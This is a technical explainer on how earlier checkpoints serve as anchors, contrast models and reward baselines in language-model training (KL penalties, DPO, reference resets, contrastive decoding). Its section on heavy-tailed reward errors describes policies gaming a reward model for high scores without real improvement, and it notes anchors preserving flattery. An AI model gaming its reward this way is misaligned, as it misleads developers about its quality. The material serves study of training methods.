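# Defining good behavior by contrast with a model's earlier checkpoint

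## What it means to define good behavior against an earlier checkpoint

A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, and its behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers save copies of the weights during training. Each copy is a checkpoint, and loading an old one restores the model as it was at that point.

Nobody has a full written definition of a good answer, so developers often define one by comparison. They take a model that behaves better and one that behaves worse, frequently two checkpoints of the same model, and treat the difference between them as the description of "better". The methods that do this differ widely but share a few terms.

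### Tokens, logits and the probability of an answer

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more likely token, but logits can be negative and do not add up to one. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the vocabulary had three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

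The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. A three-token answer with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. In practice, people usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In this example, the sum is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02. Lambert gives two reasons for using logarithms in *Course Prereqs*, a refresher for a course on training language models. Products of many small probabilities soon become too small for a computer to represent, and sums are easier to differentiate.

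A model can be treated as a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt. Researchers call the model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Lambert stresses that the distribution is separate from the procedure that picks tokens from it. With the same weights, a developer can pick the most likely token every time, draw tokens at random from the distribution, or use a more sophisticated rule. Some methods in this field change the weights, and others change only the rule for picking tokens.

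### The checkpoints a modern pipeline leaves behind

The Olmo 3 family of models is a convenient public example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), released the intermediate stages as well as the final models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training sequence for two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion weights. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. Midtraining adds 100 billion tokens of selected material, heavy on mathematics and code, and a further stage trains the model to handle long documents. The result is the base model, which continues text and has had no dedicated training as an assistant.

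Post-training then has three steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3 does this with direct preference optimization (DPO). In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each step starts from the previous step's checkpoint.

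But the sequence branches. Ai2 built three versions from the base model: "Think", which reasons at length before answering; "Instruct", which answers directly; and "RL-Zero", which skips the first two post-training steps, so its checkpoint just before reinforcement learning is the base model. A single step also has earlier and later checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues first stopped reinforcement learning on the 32B Think model after 750 updates, then resumed it and continued to 2,300 updates for a model they named Olmo 3.1.

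Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025), the release announcement, lists checkpoints from every major milestone and invites others to study how abilities emerge or to branch off at any point. Few developers publish this much. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, a close competitor, has no public base model, so outsiders cannot compare it with its starting point. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 30, 2026) announces five small base models that share one training recipe, along with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints.

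It would be natural to assume that each checkpoint is simply better than the last. The scores for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, from Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT*, show something messier:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2024 (a harder contest) | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
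| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality, rated by a model) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Math scores improve at every step. Chat quality jumps and then falls by ten points, far more than noise would explain, since Ettinger and colleagues put the typical standard deviation between repeated runs of their AlpacaEval test at about 1.2. Safety is highest at the earliest of the three checkpoints. In the 32B Think model, by contrast, the safety score rises slightly during preference training, from 64.8 to 65.3, and ends at 83.6 after the longer reinforcement learning run. Whether an earlier checkpoint is worse therefore depends on the test and the branch.

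### Measuring the difference

The basic measure is the log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities two models give the same answer. Suppose a user states a wrong date and asks for confirmation, and the model can only correct the user or agree. The earlier checkpoint gives each answer with probability 0.5, while the later one corrects with probability 0.8 and agrees with probability 0.2. The log-ratio of later to earlier is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for the correction and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for the agreement. The log-ratio is positive for an answer that training made more likely, negative for one it made less likely, and zero for one whose probability didn't change.

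Two properties of the log-ratio matter for nearly everything built on it. First, an answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so it gives a signal at each step of a long answer instead of a single score at the end. Second, it measures relative change. An answer whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand has a log-ratio of 2.3, about five times that of the correction above, even though both models are very unlikely to give it.

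Subtracting one model's logits from another's gives each token's log-ratio plus a constant that is the same for every token, so logit differences and log-ratios rank the tokens identically.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence summarizes the distance between two models in one number. It is the average log-ratio, weighted by how often the first model gives each answer. From the later checkpoint above to the earlier one, it is 0.8 × 0.47 + 0.2 × (−0.92) = 0.19. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

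The divergence depends on the order in which the models are compared. Weighting by the earlier checkpoint's probabilities, and taking the ratio of earlier to later, gives 0.22. If the later model stopped agreeing with the user altogether, the divergence from later to earlier would be just 0.69, but the divergence from earlier to later would be infinite. A developer who measures only the usual direction, from the policy to its reference, can therefore see a modest divergence even when the model has stopped giving a whole class of answers.

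Real models have too many possible answers to list, so the standard method, according to Lambert, is to sample answers from the policy, score each one under both models and average the log-ratios. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and a small sample can give a negative value, although the true divergence is never negative.

### Something to stay close to, something to move away from

An earlier checkpoint can play two opposite roles. In one, it has knowledge and fluency worth keeping, so training tries to keep the new model close to it. Manning's *Regularization*, a textbook chapter, describes the reference model as the "strong, general model from the previous training stage" and warns that a model that learns too much from one reward gets worse at everything the reward does not cover. The usual remedy is a KL anchor, a penalty that grows as the new model's answers drift from those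 of the frozen checkpoint.

In the other role, the weaker model represents the faults to avoid, and the method pushes away from it. A model used this way is a contrast model. For example, *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) generates text by choosing tokens that a large model favors much more than a small one does, so the small model's preference for a token counts against that token.

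Some methods use one checkpoint as both the baseline for measuring improvement and the anchor that limits how far the policy moves. In DPO, as Lambert derives it in *Lecture 6*, the reference model has both roles, and the log-ratio measures improvement relative to it. The two roles are compatible because the preference data determine the direction in which the policy moves away from the checkpoint, while a constant, β, sets how strongly moving far from it is penalized. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) notes that the reference in methods of this kind is typically the trained model's own starting point.

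The more recent *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses separate checkpoints as the model to move away from and the model to stay close to. The method improves a large model using the results of reinforcement learning on a small one. It rewards the large model for answers that the small model came to favor during its own reinforcement learning, meaning answers with a high log-ratio between the small model's later and earlier checkpoints. It also penalizes the large model in proportion to its KL divergence from its own starting point. Because "the reference model" can mean either kind of checkpoint, it helps to check which one a paper is using the term for.

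### Earlier checkpoints and their stand-ins

In the strict sense, an earlier checkpoint is a saved state from the same line of training. The later model began as this one, so any difference between them came from the training in between. The two also have the same number and arrangement of weights, which makes arithmetic on the weights possible, as it would not be between a 32B model and a 7B one. For example, Ettinger and colleagues average the last three checkpoints of a training stage to make the final 32B base model.

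Often there is no suitable earlier checkpoint, or running it costs too much, and researchers substitute something else.

The most common substitute for an earlier checkpoint is a smaller model from the same family. Li and colleagues paired OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, with OPT-125M, which has about a hundredth as many. They reasoned that the large model's typical failures, such as repetition and wandering off topic, are more frequent in the small one. Within the older GPT-2 family, they found that a wider gap in size gave better text. Contrasting a model with itself gave highly repetitive text, since there was nothing to subtract. But it was not enough for the second model to be weaker. When they used a crude model that looks only at short runs of words, a score for resemblance to human writing fell to 0.73, compared with 0.91 to 0.94 in their main experiments, because the crude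 model's mistakes were too unlike the large model's. Li and colleagues suggested contrasting early and later checkpoints as a next step, so in this line of work smaller models were used before earlier checkpoints.

An undertrained copy is closer to the strict case. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024) steers an image model away from a version that is smaller, less trained, or both, but has the same task and training data. The method assumes that the weaker version makes broadly similar errors in the same places, only larger. To test this, the researchers damaged a good image model to two different degrees and steered the less damaged version away from the more damaged one. The steered model scored 2.55 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, and the undamaged model scored 2.56. This is good evidence that subtraction can remove a fault, at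 least when both models have the same fault in different amounts and the experimenters introduced it themselves.

Separately trained copies of a model differ randomly as well as in quality, because each starts from different random weights and sees its data in a different order. *MolGuidance* (2025), which applies the same technique to generating molecules, warns that the gap in quality has to be large enough to outweigh these random differences. Two checkpoints from one run start from the same random weights, which removes one source of random variation, but checkpoints saved close together may differ by little except noise.

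Finally, a developer can build a bad model on purpose. Li and colleagues describe DExperts, a 2021 method that contrasts a model trained on non-toxic text with an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text. The developer can choose which fault to subtract, but must name it and collect examples of it, which gives up part of the approach's appeal. The paper on the image experiments also notes that real image models do not have the artificial damage used in the test, so a guide with that damage would not reliably steer a real model toward better images. This suggests that an anti-expert should help most where the main model already has some of the fault.

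### Four places to take the difference

A developer can use the log-ratio between two models as a reward that scores each answer, and *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) extends this to AI agents that act over many steps. A developer can also build training pairs in which a stronger model writes the answer to prefer and a weaker one writes the answer to avoid. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* describes this method with Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. Another method subtracts the contrast model's predictions from the main model's at every token during generation, which leaves the weights unchanged. The developer can instead change the weights directly by subtracting one checkpoint's weights from another's and adding the result, or a multiple of it, to a model.

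In every case, someone has to decide that the difference between two particular models represents good behavior. The DPO checkpoint of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct scores 12 points higher than the SFT checkpoint on mathematics, 27 points higher on chat quality and 3 points lower on safety. It may also differ in tone, length and habits that the benchmarks in the table don't measure. A method that defines "better" by this pair has no label to indicate which of these differences the developer wanted.

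## The earlier checkpoint as something to stay close to

The reward may measure only whether the final number in a math solution is right, or how highly a second model rates a reply. The objective therefore also includes a KL term that penalizes the policy for moving away from an earlier checkpoint, which already writes fluent, mostly sensible answers.

### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

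> E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward of an answer, E[r] is its average over the policy's answers, π₀ is the reference model, and β is a positive constant that sets the strength of the penalty for divergence.

This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives in a few lines. Since the KL divergence is an average log-ratio, both terms fit under one average, and a factor of −β comes out in front:

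> E[r − β log(π/π₀)] = −β · E[log π − log(π₀ · exp(r/β))]

The product π₀ · exp(r/β) is not a probability distribution, because it does not add up to one over all answers. Call its total Z. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, q:

> q = π₀ · exp(r/β) / Z

The objective then equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ q), where q is the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled to sum to 1. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at most zero, reaching zero only when the policy equals q, so q is the best policy.

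Suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

| Answer | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which turn the reference probabilities into 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing these by their total, 2.15, gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06, at a KL divergence of 0.30. Halving β raises the average reward to 1.59 and the divergence to 1.06. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. At β = 10 the three probabilities are 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12, close to their reference values.

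At β = 1 the policy still gives B more often than C, although C has the higher reward, because the reference model preferred B three to one. An answer that the reference model gives one time in a million would need a reward about 13 points above A's to become as likely as A. An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. (DPO, the subject of the next section, uses the same formula in reverse, to read a reward off two models.)

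### What the anchor protects, and what it keeps by default

One of the two usual arguments for the anchor is that it preserves ability. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) describes the penalty as keeping the policy's output within the range of coherent text, so that its language does not degrade and the policy retains what the base model knew.

Keeping the policy near the reference also keeps the reward model's scores meaningful. A reward model learns from human judgments of a limited set of answers, and its scores are most reliable for similar answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton as evidence that, with an imperfect reward model, performance by the true standard starts to fall once the KL divergence from the reference grows too large.

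But the anchor doesn't distinguish the checkpoint's good habits from its bad ones. Suppose answer A in the table agrees with a user's mistake. Although A has the lowest reward of the three answers, the optimal policy at β = 1 still gives it 28% of the time.

The anchor preserves faults even more strongly when the reward does not measure them. If two answers have the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same number, so the ratio between them stays the same as in the reference model at every β. A model that recommends one brand nine times as often as an equally good rival will keep doing so if the reward does not depend on the brand. The anchor therefore keeps the old checkpoint's preferences wherever the reward does not distinguish between answers, which is sensible for spelling but risky for flattery.

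### Setting and computing the penalty

Early developers varied β during training. According to Lambert, the first paper to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models set a target KL divergence and adjusted β by up to 2% after each step, raising it when the policy had drifted too far and lowering it when the policy was too close. Most later recipes use a small constant, such as 0.05 in Open-instruct, Ai2's training code.

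The penalty a program computes can also differ from the one in the formula. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO's KL term only approximates the true one. The correct pull on an answer is proportional to the log-ratio of policy to reference, log(π/π₀), while GRPO's is proportional to 1 − π₀/π. When the policy gives an answer ten times as often as the reference, these come to 2.3 and 0.9. At a thousand times as often, they are 6.9 and just under 1. GRPO's pull therefore levels off for the answers whose probability training has raised the most.

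Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition math at β = 0.05, once with the correct penalty and once with GRPO's incorrect one. The model scored 64.0% on a math test with the correct penalty and 61.3% with GRPO's. On college physics, which was not in the training data, the scores were 50.8% and 42.9%. In the same experiments a lower β gave higher scores, so even the correct penalty reduced performance somewhat.

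### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

Even a correctly computed penalty may not stop a policy from gaming its reward. Kwa and colleagues treat the measured reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error, and study cases where the error is occasionally enormous.

The theorem applies when rewards under the reference model have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In that case, for any reward target, however high, and any limit on KL divergence from the reference model, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

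For example, if the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, one answer in a million scores above 100. A policy that raises the share of those answers to one in a hundred gains at least about 1 point of average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. Only one answer in a trillion scores above 10,000. Raising the share of those answers to one in ten thousand also gains about 1 point, but at a divergence of only about 0.002, and the divergence keeps shrinking as the policy targets rarer, higher-scoring answers.

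With an exponential tail, where the probability of a reward above t is exp(−t), the same two policies have divergences of 0.94 and 1.00, so moving further into the tail does not reduce the divergence. The formula for the optimum also fails in the heavy-tailed case because Z is infinite at every β, so a developer cannot fix the problem by raising β.

If the enormous scores come from errors while true value has a light tail, such a policy earns a very high measured reward and barely diverges from the reference model, but its answers are no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

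The theorem proves that such policies exist, but whether training would find one depends on how the training runs. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together. They also prove that if the error has a light tail and is independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then lowering β enough makes the true value of the optimal policy arbitrarily large. Independence is a strong assumption, and they say real reward models seem to violate it.

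To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 texts written by a chat model scores that were roughly normally distributed, which means a light tail. They also searched for token sequences with extremely high scores. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward at a KL divergence of about 13, a very small gain for so much divergence. The heavy-tailed case therefore looks unlikely for these two models, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. That case matters more as a limit on what the anchor can guarantee. A bounded reward, such as one point for a correct answer and none otherwise, rules out the heavy tail, and many developers have since moved to rewards of that kind.

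### Training with no anchor

*DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on math problems with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and −1 for anything else. It removed the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. The model scored 50 on the AIME 2024 contest, compared with 30 when trained with plain GRPO. The report's breakdown attributes those 20 points to other changes, such as discarding problems that the model always or never solves, and does not include removing the penalty.

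DAPO still limits single steps. Once an update has raised a token's probability by 28% over the policy that generated the answers, the objective stops rewarding further increases. But this limit resets with each batch of answers. Ten such increases in a row multiply the probability by almost twelve, and no term in the objective compares the result with the original checkpoint.

Dropping the penalty has become common practice. Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the 2026 models whose developers did so, and the five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) also use none. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his coauthors found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on no penalty (β = 0). They worried more about the gap between the copy of the model that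 generates answers and the copy being trained, which grows over long tasks. Developers now often limit that gap, which keeps the model close to a version of itself from a few updates earlier.

Staying close to the earlier checkpoint can still be useful. Shah and colleagues also trained models asynchronously, with the copy that generated answers up to ten updates behind the one being trained. Training was unstable until they added a KL penalty, and a penalty of only 0.005 was enough if the program computed it suitably.

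A developer who drops the anchor assumes only that the starting checkpoint is a useful place to begin, not that it is good. Habits that the reward doesn't measure may well survive, because each update is small and trains on the model's own answers, but nothing in the objective preserves them. Dropping the anchor seems reasonable when a program can check the answers and the developer cares mostly about correctness. It is riskier for a chat model whose tone and caution came from earlier training and aren't part of the reward.

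### Resetting the reference

One compromise keeps the penalty but replaces the checkpoint. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes applying this approach, known as ProRL, to a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already learned to reason by imitating a larger one. The report argues that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to base models. When the starting model already reasons coherently, staying near it helps keep training stable and the answers varied.

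The penalty in this recipe is tiny, with β = 0.0001. Taken at face value, the formula would multiply the odds of an answer by exp(10,000) for each extra point of reward, so the anchor has almost no effect on where training should end up. It can still affect training along the way. NVIDIA found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss as training went on, which shrank the updates. To fix this, NVIDIA replaced the reference with a more recent snapshot of the policy and restarted the optimizer, typically when validation scores had fallen or stopped improving.

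Over eight successive runs, the model improved by 14.7% on math, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The resets coincided with other changes, including new data, a penalty for answers that never ended and more samples per problem, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the resets. The clearest evidence that they helped comes from the second run, where nothing else changed and validation scores that had been getting worse improved again after the reset.

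*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the reset automatic. Its method, RPG, moves the reference up to the current policy every fixed number of steps, or whenever the average divergence passes a threshold. The early controllers for β responded to high divergence by pulling the policy back toward the reference instead. RPG's best versions reached 52% on the AIME 2025 contest, against 47% for DAPO, but RPG also computes and clips its updates differently, so the resets may not account for the whole gain.

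*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each round of training reaches the exact optimum and the result becomes the next reference, t rounds at the same β equal one round with β divided by t. In the three-answer example, two rounds at β = 1 give probabilities of 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, the same as one round at β = 0.5. After ten rounds, answer C has more than 99.9% of the probability. Each round looks cautious, but together they remove the restraint on drift from the original checkpoint, which is fine if the reward is right and dangerous if the policy has found a way to game it.

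Starting with a small β can fail because real training moves in small steps and can get stuck on the way. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six, but ordinary policy-gradient training makes that answer vanishingly rare even while the average reward rises. The model then almost never samples the best answer, so it has almost nothing to learn from. A fixed anchor does not prevent this, because β has to be small for the policy to improve much, and by the time such a weak penalty has an effect, the best answer is already rare. With a strong penalty and regular resets, they prove that for most prompts the policy keeps giving the best answers at least half as often as the base model did, as long as each round comes close enough to its optimum. Their full guarantees for practical algorithms cover a simplified model with fixed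 features, so the results explain why resets might help but do not prove that resets help in a large network.

A different reason for staying close to a checkpoint is that the base model can already produce good answers. Staying close keeps those answers likely enough to be sampled until the reward can reinforce them.

Resets also change what happens to habits that don't affect the reward. In the exact formula, two equally rewarded answers keep the original ratio of their probabilities through any number of rounds, but noise in actual training makes that ratio drift. A fixed anchor pulls it back toward the original, while a reset makes the drifted ratio the new reference.

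### A moving average as the anchor

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, move the anchor slightly after every update instead of moving it all at once every so often. The anchor's weights are an exponential moving average, with each new version combining 90 to 95% of its old weights with 5 to 10% of the policy's. If the policy moves steadily, the anchor trails it by about 10 to 20 updates. At the 90% setting, the starting checkpoint's share of the anchor falls to half a percent after 50 updates, and the runs last for hundreds of updates.

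Such an anchor slows the policy without restricting where it can end up. A sudden move opens a gap between the two, and the anchor pulls the policy back. If the pull is too strong, the gap can oscillate or even grow. Zhang and Ba derive limits on the product of the learning rate, β and a measure of how sharply the model's outputs respond to its weights. If the product is no larger than the averaging coefficient, which is the share of its old weights that the anchor keeps, the gap settles smoothly. Between the coefficient and one plus the coefficient, the gap oscillates but stays under control. At or above one plus the coefficient, training is unstable.

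A model with 3 billion weights was trained to answer questions using a search engine. Its average score over seven test sets was 31.2% using GRPO with a fixed anchor and 34.8% with a moving anchor. The score rose to 41.6% when the divergence was also computed exactly for the most likely tokens at each step, instead of being estimated from the one token sampled. Most of the gain therefore came from measuring the divergence better. On six math test sets, the moving anchor alone raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-weight model from 50.3% to 52.8%.

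Zhang and Ba still needed some penalty, since training that updated all the weights collapsed without one. This suggests that part of the benefit people credit to staying near a good checkpoint comes from preventing overly abrupt changes to the policy. Staying near a recent copy of the policy can do that even if the original was bad. But it can't preserve the original's manners or caution if they fade slowly enough, because each new copy will have lost some of them too.

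## The earlier checkpoint as the zero point of reward

The formula for the KL-anchored optimum gives the best policy for a given reward and reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) inverts this formula. If a policy is optimal for some reward, comparing it with its reference model recovers that reward, so there is no need to train a separate reward model.

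### Solving for the reward

The optimal policy is π = π₀ · exp(r/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

> r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z

An answer's reward is therefore β times its log-ratio, plus a constant. Z is a sum over all answers to a prompt, so the constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt but differs between prompts.

In the three-answer example at β = 1, the log-ratios of A, B and C are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Adding log Z, which is 0.77, gives back the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With real text, nobody can sum over every possible answer, so Z and the absolute rewards stay unknown. But the log-ratios still give the difference in reward between C and A, which is 1.23 − (−0.77) = 2.

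Comparing two answers requires only the gap between their rewards. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, assumes that each answer has a reward and that a person prefers one answer to another with probability σ(gap in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. When both answers belong to the same prompt, their rewards include the same constant, β log Z, which cancels in the gap.

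DPO trains the policy to make the observed preferences as probable as possible under this model. For each pair, the loss is

> −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

The quantity β log(π/π₀) is the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be written in this form after subtracting a constant for each prompt, which changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

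### What the loss does during training

Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every answer has an implicit reward of zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Each update then raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of

> β · σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen)

The σ factor starts at 0.5, falls to 0.12 when the chosen response leads by 2, and rises to 0.88 when it trails by 2. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model's text degenerate.

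These weights also explain how DPO reaches the right gap. Suppose 100 people compare C with A, and 88 choose C, the share expected from a reward gap of 2. When the implicit gap reaches 2, each of the 88 votes for C has a weight of 0.12, and each of the 12 votes for A has a weight of 0.88. The total weights on the two sides are then equal, so the gap stops growing.

Real datasets often have only one label per pair. With no opposing label, widening the gap between the two log-ratios always lowers the loss. In practice, the gap stops growing because the developer ends training or because other examples move the weights in other directions. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant that Lambert describes, instead sets a fixed target of 1/(2β) for the gap and penalizes overshooting it.

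In this loss, the reference sets the zero point of the implicit reward and, together with β, limits how far the policy moves. A reward gap of 2 requires the odds of C against A to grow by a factor of e^(2/β), which is 7.4 at β = 1, 55 at β = 0.5, and about 485 million at β = 0.1, a common setting. Small changes at each token can produce even the largest of these factors, because the odds between two long answers are products over hundreds of tokens.

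Because DPO's reference never changes, a program can compute its probabilities once and store them, which Lambert says cuts peak memory by about half. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on models with up to 6 billion weights. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of forum posts beat human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. In a test with movie reviews and a known reward, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Both methods have the same optimum in theory, so PPO did worse because it was hard to run well, not because its goal was worse.

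### More likely than before

Because the log-ratio measures relative change, a high implicit reward means an answer has become more likely, not that it is likely. In the example at β = 1, C rose from 0.10 to 0.34 and B only from 0.30 to 0.38, so C has the higher implicit reward even though B is still more likely.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show that a model's implicit reward can distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones even when the model fails to generate correct ones itself. They trained a 1-billion-weight model on pairs of routes through a network of points. The chosen response was always a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every point exactly once, and the rejected one was not. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be very hard. On new networks, the implicit reward was higher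 for the correct route 99.3% of the time, but the same model produced no correct routes when it had to write its own. Correct routes had become more likely relative to incorrect ones, but they had started out so unlikely that the model still never wrote them.

Whether a high implicit reward means that an answer is good depends on the preferences used to train the policy. The average implicit reward of a policy's own answers equals β times its KL divergence from the reference, which is never negative. A model trained to be rude will therefore also have a positive average implicit reward on its own answers.

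### How well implicit rewards judge new answers

The usual alternative is a trained reward model, which adds one layer to a language model that turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. Developers can train both kinds on the same pairs with the same loss. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared them in models with 2 to 7 billion weights and found that the implicit reward consistently did worse.

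Razin and colleagues found a more specific pattern. They trained both kinds from six models of 1 to 8 billion weights and measured how often each scored the better answer higher:

| Training data | Test data | Trained reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
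| Math | New math pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward does badly when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. In a simpler experiment, the chosen responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed, with four phrasings of each. The implicit reward and a trained reward model both ranked those phrasings perfectly. On paraphrases, the trained reward model was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

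This happens because raising the probability of one way to agree lowers the probability of other words that could have come in the same place, including other ways to agree. A paraphrase of a chosen response can therefore lose implicit reward. A trained reward model has no such competition, and it gives similar scores to phrasings with similar internal representations. Razin and colleagues also tested implicit rewards without the reference and found that the reference did not explain the gap. The weakness seems to come from computing rewards from token probabilities, not from comparing those probabilities with an earlier checkpoint's.

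The third row of the table shows that implicit rewards are not always worse, but Razin and colleagues don't determine when they might be reliably better. For now, a developer who wants to score answers from a different model, or in a different style, has good reason to distrust an implicit reward until they have tested it on such answers.

### When the reference prefers the wrong answer

A reference model can give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO then reduces the weight on the pair too early, which they call premature satisfaction. In their example, with β = 1, the reference's log-probability for the chosen response is 3 below that for the rejected one, and training narrows this gap to 1. The policy is still 2.7 times as likely to produce the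 rejected response, but because the gap is 2 smaller than the reference's, DPO's weight on the pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. A loss that ignored the reference would give the pair a weight of 0.73.

The objection is mathematically correct, but the size of the effect depends on β. At β = 0.1, the same pair would have a weight of 0.45, and the deficits would have to be ten times as large to reduce it to 0.12. Deficits that large are possible in a long answer because the differences add up over every token.

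On UltraFeedback, a widely used set of chat preferences, Yuan and colleagues found that even a reference already trained to rank the pairs by probability put about 45% of them in the wrong order. This does not mean the reference had bad judgment 45% of the time. Some of these pairs probably just have a longer chosen response, and a longer answer is usually less probable because its probability is a product of more factors. Also, a model writing an answer never has to choose between the two responses in a pair.

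Their fix, HyPO, changes one term in DPO's loss. When the reference favors the rejected response, HyPO treats the reference as neutral. Otherwise, the loss is unchanged. In otherwise identical training runs, the policy gave the chosen response the higher probability in 60.4% of test pairs with HyPO, compared with 55.9% with DPO. HyPO's answers also beat DPO's in 55.9% of direct comparisons. These results suggest that premature satisfaction does some harm in practice. But Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that if the reference disagrees with a label that is wrong, HyPO pushes the policy toward the mistake harder than DPO does.

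A more serious problem arises when the reference assigns almost no probability to the desired behavior. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one and tends to lose the larger model's rarer behaviors. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, compared preference training before distillation with preference training after it. In the SmolLM2 models, training after distillation gave substantially lower reward and fewer desired answers. The comparison changes both the reference and the model being trained, so it does not isolate the effect of the reference.

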